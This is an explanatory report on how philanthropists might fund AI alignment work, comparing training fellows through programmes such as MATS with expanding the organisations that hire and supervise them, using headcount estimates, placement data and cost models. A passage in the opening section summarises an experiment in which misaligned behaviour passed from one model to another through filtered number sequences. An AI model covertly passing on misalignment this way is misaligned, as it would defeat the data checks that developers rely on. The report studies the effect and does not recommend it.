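# Funding AI alignment: training new researchers or expanding the organisations that can employ them

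## How people enter alignment research, and why funders face a choice

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of this work is experimental. In one project at the AI company Anthropic, research fellows had a model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to favour owls too. Misaligned behaviour also transferred this way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models shared the same base model. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, policy and governance, and most headcounts cover the wider field.

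Four kinds of employer pay people to do alignment research: AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR; university groups; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The companies and governments pay for their own teams. The nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy, and the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A philanthropic funder who wants more alignment research can pay to train people who might do it, or can help organisations hire and supervise people who have already trained. Often both are worth doing, but they compete for the same money and the same few supervisors.

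### From a reading group to a job

Adam Kaufman arrived at Harvard thinking that superintelligence would be frightening but that nobody would build it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group organised by the student-run Harvard AI Safety Team and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then did MATS, a research fellowship, at Redwood, took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes his account and about a dozen others. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving and chose people whose work she already admired, so Kaufman's story shows how someone can enter the field, but not how likely others are to succeed by the same route.

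The first step, learning the basic arguments, is cheap. University groups and online courses, of which BlueDot Impact's are the best known, teach them through discussion, without supervised research. Coefficient Giving funds both the groups and the courses. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports the university groups, had three staff in January 2026. Many newcomers then try a first project under a mentor, often part-time, for instance through SPAR, a large training programme that Kairos also runs.

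Competitive fellowships come next. In these programmes, newcomers spend a few months doing research under a mentor. For its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) offers each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, the two monthly sums come to about $30,000 per fellow, excluding housing, meals, travel and MATS's own staff. Donors pay for much of this; MATS thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. About 100 mentors, many of them employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood, supervise about 120 fellows in each cohort, so the fellowship takes up the time of people whom employers also need to train new staff. Some companies also run their own fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced one in April, with its own researchers as mentors.

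Getting in is hard. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants. Language models screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against a rubric to narrow the pool further, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or an interview and ranked 189, and MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of the original pool (MATS, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). The burden on applicants is mostly time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on an earlier round without getting an offer: four on the general form, thirteen on applications to individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test.

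What happens to rejected fellowship applicants depends partly on the rejection letter. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from about 20 organisations. Nearly all the letters advise applying again, and almost half recommend BlueDot. That recommendation sends applicants who finished BlueDot's course a year ago back to the first step into the field.

A fellow who completes the programme still has to find an employer, who will pay a salary and assign someone to supervise. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about this step in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers, meaning people who can set a research direction and supervise others. Organisations without enough of them hire candidates who need little supervision, and trust a reference from a researcher they know above credentials, interviews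 or even publications. The queues are long all the same. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post to the interviewers of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who also heard of posts that stay empty for months. (Most of their interviewees were experienced professionals changing careers, which makes this weaker evidence about fellows.)

People in the field use "the pipeline" to mean the courses, fellowships and grants that turn newcomers into candidates for alignment jobs. How many of these candidates find jobs depends on absorption capacity, the number of new people that organisations can hire and supervise in a given period without their work getting worse. Teichman's interviewees thought this capacity was small even where money was available, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops. If they are right, supervision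 is the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage currently limits output and adding more of other inputs would change little. Doubling the number of fellows would then mostly lengthen the queue for jobs. However, Teichman presents his findings as a synthesis of impressions, and his study did not measure how many juniors a senior researcher can mentor.

### How many people, and how many jobs

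In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that there were 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, a headcount in which two half-time workers count as one) in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025, his estimates had risen to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. For the later estimates, he used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. He looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of people working on safety. He fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. Non-technical work grew by about 30% a year.

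The growth rate is less reliable than the total. McAleese applied each organisation's 2025 size to every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, contributes 30 safety researchers to the 2010 total. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, while the model gives about 50. A worse problem for anyone choosing between training and hiring is that the curve rises only when someone founds an organisation. If an existing team triples in size, the method raises the totals for every year since its founding and records no growth. McAleese's two totals imply faster growth, about 26% a year for technical staff and 40% for the whole field, but his second list also includes organisations that the first left out.

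The total covers only people at organisations that McAleese recognised as doing AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who work on alignment without the label, and many people at Chinese institutes. He inferred the size of company teams from their research agendas and publications, and one edition of his list has 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, which some readers thought was low. The list also overcounts in places. One broad research centre is listed with 25 FTEs, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count. On balance, the total is probably too low. One reader, extrapolating from McAleese's upward revisions of his earlier figures, estimated the shortfall at 50 to 100%.

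A figure in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* supports the same conclusion. The article reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 workers, about nine in ten would be former BlueDot participants, which is very hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal larger than McAleese found, or BlueDot counts many jobs as "AI safety" that he would not.

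In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research fellowships in 2026 and puts the acceptance rate at many of these programmes below 3%, based on her own unpublished research. Kairos and Constellation, another organisation that runs fellowships, estimate about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others for the same year. Zurek was a fellow on a Constellation programme, so the two estimates may share a source, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The 3% rate doesn't apply to every programme, as the MATS figure shows. It is also a share of applications rather than people, so someone who applies to six programmes is counted six times.

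Annual growth of 21% on 600 technical FTEs and 30% on 500 others would create about 275 new posts a year. If all 2,300 fellows sought these posts, there would be more than eight fellows for each one.

That ratio is unreliable. It counts fellowships rather than people, and some people do more than one. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, went through 647 alumni profiles from nine of the later-stage programmes and found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. His data come from LinkedIn, where people tend to leave out the less prestigious programmes, so the true overlap is probably higher. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) includes a researcher with a doctorate in alignment who had already completed two technical fellowships elsewhere. Many fellows are also students who go back to their degrees or start a doctorate, and will want a job in three years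 rather than this autumn. The figure of 275 is net growth at the organisations on McAleese's list, so it leaves out vacancies from people who quit. It also barely includes hiring by the AI companies, which may be the largest employers. Dates complicate the comparison too, because a fellowship can span two calendar years, as OpenAI's does from September 2026 to February 2027.

On the generous assumptions that the field is twice as large as McAleese found and grows by 40% a year, it would add 880 posts a year. Subtracting a fifth from the 2,300 for people counted twice leaves about 1,840, or about two for each post, and excluding students who return to university would lower that ratio further. Fellows therefore probably outnumber new jobs, but by how much is unclear. Clay's rough finding that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety would be hard to reconcile with the eight-to-one figure.

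Even a firm ratio of applicants to posts would not settle the funding question, because a post can stay empty despite many applicants if none of them has the particular skill it needs. People who argue about "talent" have been slow to distinguish the number of applicants from the skills they have.

### From talent gaps to four positions

The argument began in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its early members thought mainly about where to donate. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argued that they should pay more attention to shortages of talent than to shortages of money. It considered a cause constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to the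 worker's salary, and it gave AI safety as an example. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining good proposals. Other wealthy donors were willing to pay but saw too few people to fund. Higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested in the subject.

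Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* records Vipul Naik's objection that organisations complaining of a talent shortage might simply be paying too little. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued in 2018 that the shortages differ from cause to cause. The same year, 80,000 Hours took back much of its own slogan in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which held that fields run short of specific skills and hardly ever of talent in general. The article also calculated that if an organisation with ten equally paid staff must raise everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the eleventh costs about twice what the others did. It added that an organisation may have enough money and good applicants and still be unable to grow because it has nobody to manage them, a limit later called absorption capacity.

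80,000 Hours' 2021 update, *Is effective altruism growing?*, returned to the idea of a funding "overhang", meaning more money than people able to put it to use. In 2024 MATS held 31 interviews to find out whom technical teams needed, and reported the results in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The large AI companies wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog, while growing organisations of 10 to 30 staff gave equal priority to people who could manage and communicate. About eighteen months later, Teichman's interviewees talked most about supervision. Funding had also grown greatly by then. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants from its main donor in 2026 at roughly $1 billion.

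This has led to four positions on how to spend the money. Bergal and others would train more entrants, because a little time spent recruiting a capable friend may add that friend's whole career to the field. A second group would expand existing organisations by paying for the managers and senior staff they need to take on juniors. Others would found new organisations, which bring their own leaders and jobs, although Zurek found no solid evidence on whether founders are scarce. Some would stop treating headcount as the goal, because they doubt that more people doing the current kinds of work, or working for the current employers, will solve the problem. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought it would be a good thing if recent recruitment had produced few new employees for the AI companies.

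## The case for training more people

A researcher who spends a month on her own experiments adds a month of research to the field, but if she spends it persuading an equally able friend to take up alignment, and he does, she adds the rest of his career. She has used a little of her time to almost double what she will achieve in her life. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* starts from this comparison, which people in the field call the multiplier effect. Bergal uses it to support what she calls capacity-building, in which she includes university groups, courses, fellowships, conferences, career advice and writing for newcomers.

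Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building. She later gave up the research grants because she thought capacity-building did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She sees better research projects to fund now, but still considers capacity-building badly underrated.

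### What the multiplier depends on

As Bergal acknowledges, the argument assumes that the work the recruiter gives up is not too valuable and that it is reasonably easy to recruit people as able as the recruiter.

Suppose a researcher spends a full year trying to recruit someone who, if she succeeds, will work in the field for twenty years. On average, the attempt adds more research than it takes away if its chance of success is better than one in twenty, or one in ten if the recruit is half as productive as she is. Those odds are easy to beat. Breaking even is much harder if the recruit would have entered the field anyway. If she spends the year bringing him in six months early, the field loses half a year of research even if she succeeds, and she would have to speed up two people to break even. The argument therefore holds even if most attempts fail, but it depends heavily on whether programmes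 recruit people who would otherwise have had different careers or only bring them in sooner.

Bergal thinks that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo Research, METR, Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams could found a capacity-building organisation or help set the strategy of one, and would do more good that way. A marginal hire is someone the organisation would not have hired if it had one post fewer. This is her intuition, as she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Her claim is more plausible because the jobs call for different strengths. Running programmes takes initiative, social skill and operational ability, which someone can have without being an outstanding researcher. Founders may also give up almost no other work. For example, full-time students at Stanford started MATS alongside their degrees.

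Bergal asked four people who did not work on capacity-building what they thought. Julian Hazell, then a colleague at Coefficient Giving, would move many people out of research and policy and into capacity-building. Trevor Levin, another colleague, endorsed the post and added that many projects lack only a founder or a couple of strong hires. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also thinks the field does too little capacity-building, but he would have researchers spend more time on it without leaving their research jobs, because he thinks the two kinds of work help each other.

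Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was the most guarded. He did not know how many marginal hires have the ability Bergal describes, but thought that anyone who has it should strongly consider using it. He sees MATS and Redwood as following two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and finds it very unclear which is better. He thinks that MATS looks at least competitive, and that events have discredited the sort of reasoning that would have led people to avoid it in its early days. His answer deserves more weight than the colleagues' endorsements because he runs one of the organisations whose recruits Bergal would redirect, but it is conditional on an ability that nobody has measured.

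Bergal's post does not address how crowding affects the value of new entrants. If hundreds of people have applied for the same job, an employer loses little when a marginal hire is redirected, because it can take the next applicant. But the newcomers whom the redirected hire brings in will join the same queue. Crowding therefore supports Bergal's first premise but makes each extra entrant less valuable. Her argument avoids this problem if the new entrants differ from the people already waiting. One commenter on her post said that much capacity-building effort now goes towards policy researchers, operations staff, managers and recruiters, and Bergal's own list of projects she would like to see includes programmes for mid-career professionals. The case for training more of those people is stronger than the case for training more people in general.

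Recruiting can also do harm, and the multiplier applies to that too. Bergal mentions efforts that misrepresent the arguments to a wide audience, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who damage the field. A commenter suggested that earlier recruitment around AI risk had, loosely speaking, produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably make its record strongly negative. Bergal answered that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with the movement that worries about catastrophic risk. She added that recruitment will speed up AI much less from now on, because AI attracts so much other money and interest. Her point about the future is more convincing, since a few hundred fellows are a large addition to a field of one or two thousand people but a tiny addition to the AI industry. Another commenter, writing on behalf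 of MATS, reported that eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. People disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies should count among the eight.

### How easily people change career

Bergal supports her second premise with surveys from 2020 and 2023, in which her team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them there. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name, without a list to choose from, the four influences that had mattered most to their current path. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

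These are some of the answers from her longer list:

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI safety course that became BlueDot's | 5 | 2% |

Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations, which know the people they have helped. Coefficient Giving ran the survey, so respondents may already have had its grantees in mind when they answered. The answers mostly describe what happened between 2020 and 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and Bergal warns against treating them as evidence of what works best now.

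The survey also reached only people who had entered the field or looked likely to, so it cannot show how many members of the same university groups chose other careers. Having 82 people name a group would be a remarkable record if those groups had 500 members in total, but a modest one if they had 50,000. People who put a group or programme in their top four might also have made the same career choice without it. The 60% figure makes it hard to believe that programmes have no effect on careers, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

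Most of the support for training in the table is for groups, advice, conferences and essays, which reach people early and cost little per person. MATS was still in its early cohorts at the time of the survey, so its six mentions are weak evidence about the programme today. A funder who wants to pay for ten weeks of stipends and computing needs other evidence.

Individual histories help to distinguish careers that changed from careers that only sped up. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. But a call with 80,000 Hours at university had persuaded him to explore AI safety before deciding, and he spent the year after graduating on three AI safety internships instead, so his career does seem to have changed. Hazell thinks he would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but a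 career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that taking AI safety seriously would have taken about six months longer without friends at Oxford. Like Kaufman's story, these accounts cannot show how common each pattern is. However, all three people could truthfully have named a programme in their top four, and the survey would have counted Nanda's answer and Hazell's in the same way.

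Bergal also argues that capacity-building works quickly. She has often seen people, even university students, start doing useful work within a year of first getting involved, so she thinks most capacity-building is still worthwhile if advanced AI is close.

### Where graduates go

Programmes that train researchers usually report how many of their alumni now work in the field. MATS's figures are the best known. According to those cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 80% of alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an AI safety organisation, most prominently Apollo Research. Zurek thinks MATS's prestige may help its alumni find jobs and expects lower figures from short or remote programmes.

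Clay's figure in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* of about 80% still in the field, most of them at nonprofits, comes from quick work. He used AI tools to extract employment data and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. A larger problem is that, by his estimate, the LinkedIn profiles he found cover only between a third and a half of all alumni. He had 218 for MATS, while a commenter pointed out that the programme claims 446. People who have left AI safety have less reason to list a fellowship in it, though some senior people may also drop it from their profiles. If none of the missing alumni were still in the field, the true rate would be between 27% and 40%. If half of them were, it would be between 60% and 65%. The second assumption seems much more reasonable than the first, but Clay's data can't be used to test either.

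"Working on AI safety" also covers different situations. *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), as quoted by a commenter on Bergal's post, put 49% of alumni in jobs or internships on alignment or control and another 29% in independent alignment research. Independent researchers usually live on grants, so they still need philanthropic money, and they may have no supervisor. *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* followed scholars who continued their research after the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% had joined technical safety organisations; 33% were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing doctorates. Another 17% had found no employment by December 2024. Most had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded.

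Later cohorts may have done far better. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and received 123 replies. Its table by cohort, which covers 106 of them, implies that about 95% were at AI safety organisations and about 81% were at frontier AI companies, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. These figures don't show how MATS alumni divide between companies and nonprofits. The survey was also voluntary and, MATS says, attracted successful and engaged alumni, so its results are best treated as upper limits.

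The survey is more useful on what alumni think they gained. Thirty-two credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better research skills benefit the field whoever the employer is, while a stronger résumé mainly helps its owner compete with other candidates, though it may also help employers tell candidates apart.

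Other programmes report widely varying results. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, examines what 17 programmes publish about themselves. LASR Labs, which runs a small research programme, claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but makes the claim only in recruitment posts. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot reports that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or stating how many graduates it counted. MATS and the technical training programme ARENA publish fuller reports, with more modest figures and some account of their limitations. Only two of the 17 programmes disclosed the response rate of the survey behind their claims. The differences between these figures are therefore weak evidence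 of which programme trains people best.

### What one more researcher costs

A placement rate measures what happened after a programme. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. According to Thomas-Walters, a placement has this impact only if the person would not have reached the job anyway and the employer would not have filled it with someone equally good. If either condition fails, the programme changes who holds a job, or how soon, without adding a researcher to the field.

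In MATS's 2024 analysis of its alumni, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak basis for that figure, since someone who saw only a one-in-ten chance that the publication would not have happened could honestly choose it. Fewer than half of alumni replied. In the same report, 30% of alumni said that they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters finds this the most telling result, because people so determined to do alignment research are the most likely to have found another way in. She suspects that MATS may be measuring how well it chooses people and reporting that as the programme's effect.

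The estimated cost of adding an AI safety worker through training depends heavily on how many participants would have entered the field anyway. In 2022 the organisers of an early run of BlueDot's online alignment course accepted 342 people, at a cost of £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. They judged from application forms that 18 of the participants were already working on AI safety. By 2024 they could find 123 doing so close to full-time, an increase of 105, which puts the cost at about £1,400 per new worker. But 85 of the 105 had said in their applications that they already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had planned something different or had no plans, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered without the course. Counting all 20 and nobody else raises the cost to about £7,500 each, more than five times as much.

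Even £7,500 is very little to pay for a career, but the figure is incomplete because a reading course does not get anyone a job. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo, received personal grants and then did MATS. He also credits colleagues who encouraged him and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting money. If he needed all of these, each funder can correctly claim that Apollo would not exist without it. A donor estimating the cost of producing another Hobbhahn has to add up all the funders' costs. If each programme divides only its own budget by the same alumni, each will look cheaper than the whole route. Many fellows in Clay's data attended more than one programme, so this double counting is common.

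Fellowships cost far more than courses; at MATS, stipends and computing alone come to about $30,000 per fellow. A hypothetical programme that spends $50,000 on each of 100 fellows costs $5 million. If 80 of them go on to work in the field, the cost per placement is $62,500. If half of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the programme has added 40 researchers at $125,000 each. If half of the jobs those 40 took would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, it has added 20 researchers at $250,000 each.

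In general, if *C* is the total cost, *N* the number of graduates in the field, *a* the share of them who would have entered anyway, and *r* the share of the remaining jobs that someone equally good would have filled, the cost of each additional researcher is *C* / [*N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)]. The invented programme gives these results:

| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per additional researcher if no job would have been filled equally well | Cost if half would have been |
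|---|---|---|
| 0% | $62,500 | $125,000 |
| 25% | $83,000 | $167,000 |
| 50% | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| 75% | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $625,000 | $1,250,000 |

The cost rises slowly at first and then very fast as the first share grows. A funder who is unsure whether that share is 25% or 50% can tolerate the uncertainty, but between 50% and 90% the cost varies by a factor of five. Nothing published about any fellowship narrows the range further than 50% to 90%.

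All the same, most of these prices compare well with the cost of employing someone. An organisation that pays a researcher $150,000 a year will spend more than $1 million on salary within seven years, so a one-off cost of $250,000 to find and train that person is not obviously excessive. Training can be worth its cost even when most graduates would have entered the field anyway. The assumption about jobs is harder to defend. If employers can hire and supervise only a fixed number of people, every fellow who is hired takes a post that someone else would have had, and *r* is close to 100%. The programme then adds only the difference in quality between the fellow and the runner-up.

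That difference may still be worth paying for. A commenter on the audit noted that fellowships also save employers from having to find and assess candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this would be a real service even if a programme produced no additional placements. She suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done without the person they chose. The only similar evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, which described 15 of its headhunting placements as cases where the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. None of the 17 training programmes had published comparable evidence.

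Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, objects that the cost per additional researcher measures the wrong thing. He says the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that getting people hired who otherwise would not have been comes second. In the worked example, 40 fellows would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship brings each of them in six months sooner, the field gains 20 years of research that the cost per additional researcher does not count. This adds 5% to the work of the 40 additional researchers if their careers last ten years, or about 17% if only the next three years count. In both cases, most of the benefit still comes from people who would not otherwise have entered. Kidd's objection is therefore strongest if there are few such people, or if fellowships save much more than six months. There is little evidence on how much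 time they save. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni reported publishing more than six months sooner because of the programme, and another 14% between one and six months sooner.

### Comparing fellows with the applicants who just missed out

The obvious way to measure a fellowship's effect is to compare the people it accepted with the people it nearly accepted. No AI safety training programme appears to have published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, ERA, SPAR and the fellowships at Anthropic and Constellation, and found that none had published one, nor a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. She estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on such programmes so far. She also notes that Kairos had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a shallow retrospective of around 80 people.

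Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but kept the work private, so other donors cannot check it or learn from it. He does not say whether it included rejected applicants. The nearest published evidence comes from outside AI safety. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* found that the scores organisers gave applicants to a student effective altruism programme did not predict who stayed involved. The organisers knew of perhaps three people who had become involved after being rejected. This might mean that the fellowship mattered a great deal, or that people seldom return to a group that turned them down.

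Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity to measure how programmes affect applicants' careers. Programmes score their applicants and admit those above some cutoff. People just above the cutoff should be much like people just below it, so the programme probably caused any sudden difference in their later careers. Her main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admissions decision, which researchers could usually check on LinkedIn without a survey. The programmes already hold the scores, but they would need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis, to reuse them for this purpose.

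The method works only if scores near the cutoff predict little about who will do well, and some evidence supports this. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test strongly predicted who got in but had no relation to mentors' later ratings of those admitted. However, the interviews and work tests before the mentors' final ranking may reveal weaknesses that the application does not show. In that case, the people mentors turned down would have done somewhat worse than those accepted even if neither group had taken part, and the comparison would overstate the programme's effect.

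Thomas-Walters worries that most programmes are too small to study on their own, but comparing applicants who received offers with those on the waiting list could detect a large effect at MATS. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Suppose that eighteen months later, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second work in AI safety. The standard error of that 20-point gap is about 7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A 10-point gap would be only about one and a half standard errors, which is inconclusive. Pooling four cohorts of this size would halve the standard error and make the smaller gap detectable too.

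The result would need careful interpretation, because some near-misses will enter another fellowship the same season and others will apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 previous applicants in the summer 2026 pool, or 26%. A comparison with near-misses would measure what MATS adds to a field that already has a dozen or more similar programmes, which is useful to a donor deciding whether to enlarge one of them. It would not measure what the field would lose if all of them closed.

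An organiser from ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, raised a different objection on the audit's comment page. In a typical group of 15, he expects the best three participants to have more impact than the other twelve combined, and no rejected applicant to be as strong as those three. On that view, a study of applicants near the admissions cutoff would miss most of the bootcamp's impact. Replying to another commenter who asked about exceptional participants, Thomas-Walters argued that such people are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may do less for them than their later achievements suggest. Nobody in the discussion offered data on this. Thomas-Walters concedes that her method estimates the effect on borderline applicants and cannot give the average for a whole cohort. It is therefore useful for deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of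 60, but of little use for deciding whether the programme should exist.

The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a full cost per outcome and an attempt to account for alumni who did not reply. It still lacks a comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort.

Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and draw lots among its best applicants for one round. Kidd replied that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that every cohort counts if advanced AI is only a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design avoids that problem because it uses decisions MATS has already made. The lottery would also have conflicted with MATS's selection process, in which unpaid mentors choose their own fellows.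 Kidd regards these mentors as the programme's main clients and will not risk losing them, because he thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

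## The case for expanding existing organisations

If strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, as Kidd thinks, a funder might do more good by paying research organisations to employ people who can mentor and to free their current mentors from other work. This would help only if organisations are turning away good candidates because nobody has time to supervise them, and if money can change that.

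Most of the evidence about supervision comes from Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research. He spoke mainly to founders, team and programme leads, and hiring managers at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the conversations concerned technical research, so his remarks on governance are based on fewer people. Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself, and he seldom says how many people described a given problem, so it is unclear how many raised supervision.

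MATS has a stake in the results, since it runs fellowships and asked for donations at the end of the write-up. That is a reason to discount the study's praise of fellowships as a route to employment, but less of a reason to doubt its finding about supervision, because a field with plenty of juniors and too few supervisors has less need of the junior researchers MATS trains.

### How a shortage of supervisors limits hiring

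People new to research need help choosing a question small enough to answer and recognising when an experiment isn't worth continuing. Teichman calls the ability to make these judgements without constant guidance "research taste", and considers it perhaps the hardest skill to develop. An organisation that takes on juniors faster than its senior researchers can guide them risks overwhelming its existing staff.

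Supervision also takes up senior researchers' time for years. Suppose a senior researcher can guide four juniors at once, and each junior takes three years to become independent. She can then take on four new people every three years, so thirty such supervisors could take on 40 newcomers a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why a field can have many mentors and few openings.

When supervisors have no spare time, managers become wary of hiring mistakes, because a weak recruit would use up guidance that a better one needed. They therefore place the most trust in evidence from people who have worked with the candidate. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

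An able candidate who has never worked with anyone in the field has no such evidence, and can't easily get it without a job or a fellowship. Some of these candidates would have become senior researchers after a few years of supervision, so rejecting them prolongs the shortage of supervisors that made organisations so selective. This is a good argument for paying to expand now rather than waiting for more supervisors.

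Teichman heard that people at a few large, well-established organisations had time to supervise new staff, but internal headcount rules prevented hiring. A donor can't do much about that. AI companies also separate safety research from building safety measures into their products, and they fill the product roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the production systems. Philanthropic money for expansion is therefore mainly useful to nonprofits, and perhaps to university groups.

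Employers may also be selective because they can't find enough candidates they trust. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a programme has mentors and money but still leaves places empty, the organisers either have too few applicants who meet their standard or can't pick them out among thousands of applications. Employers may have the same difficulty, and some vacancies may stay open even though a supervisor is available. Teichman's interviews can't distinguish a shortage of supervisors from a shortage of trusted candidates, because a manager who says "we can only take people who need little supervision" might be describing either.

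### The hires that make room for others

Research managers, like senior researchers, can raise the limit. They support and supervise researchers without necessarily leading the research. A manager might run the weekly meetings, keep projects on schedule and give feedback on drafts, leaving the senior researcher to choose the direction. Zurek finds that research managers are particularly hard to recruit. She also points out that they don't need to be outstanding researchers, so some people now competing for research posts might do more good as managers.

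Suppose three senior researchers each supervise four juniors, and their organisation hires a research manager for $200,000 a year to take over some of the routine supervision. If each senior researcher can then supervise six juniors, the manager creates six places at about $33,000 a year each, a modest addition to each new junior's $150,000 salary. If the manager makes room for only two more juniors in total, the figure is $100,000 per place, and the organisation might do better to spend the money on someone who needs no supervision. Nobody seems to have published data on which case is more typical.

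Heads of operations and chiefs of staff create capacity less directly. A head of operations manages contracts, pay, recruitment and internal systems, and a chief of staff handles coordination and follow-up for a leader. When these posts are empty, founders and researchers do this work instead of their own. Zurek interviewed five senior operations professionals and had access to unpublished data. She argues that one vacancy in these posts can stop an organisation from growing, and that a good head of operations might allow it to hire several more researchers. She adds that organisations usually want both experience and commitment to AI safety, but candidates tend to be short on one or the other.

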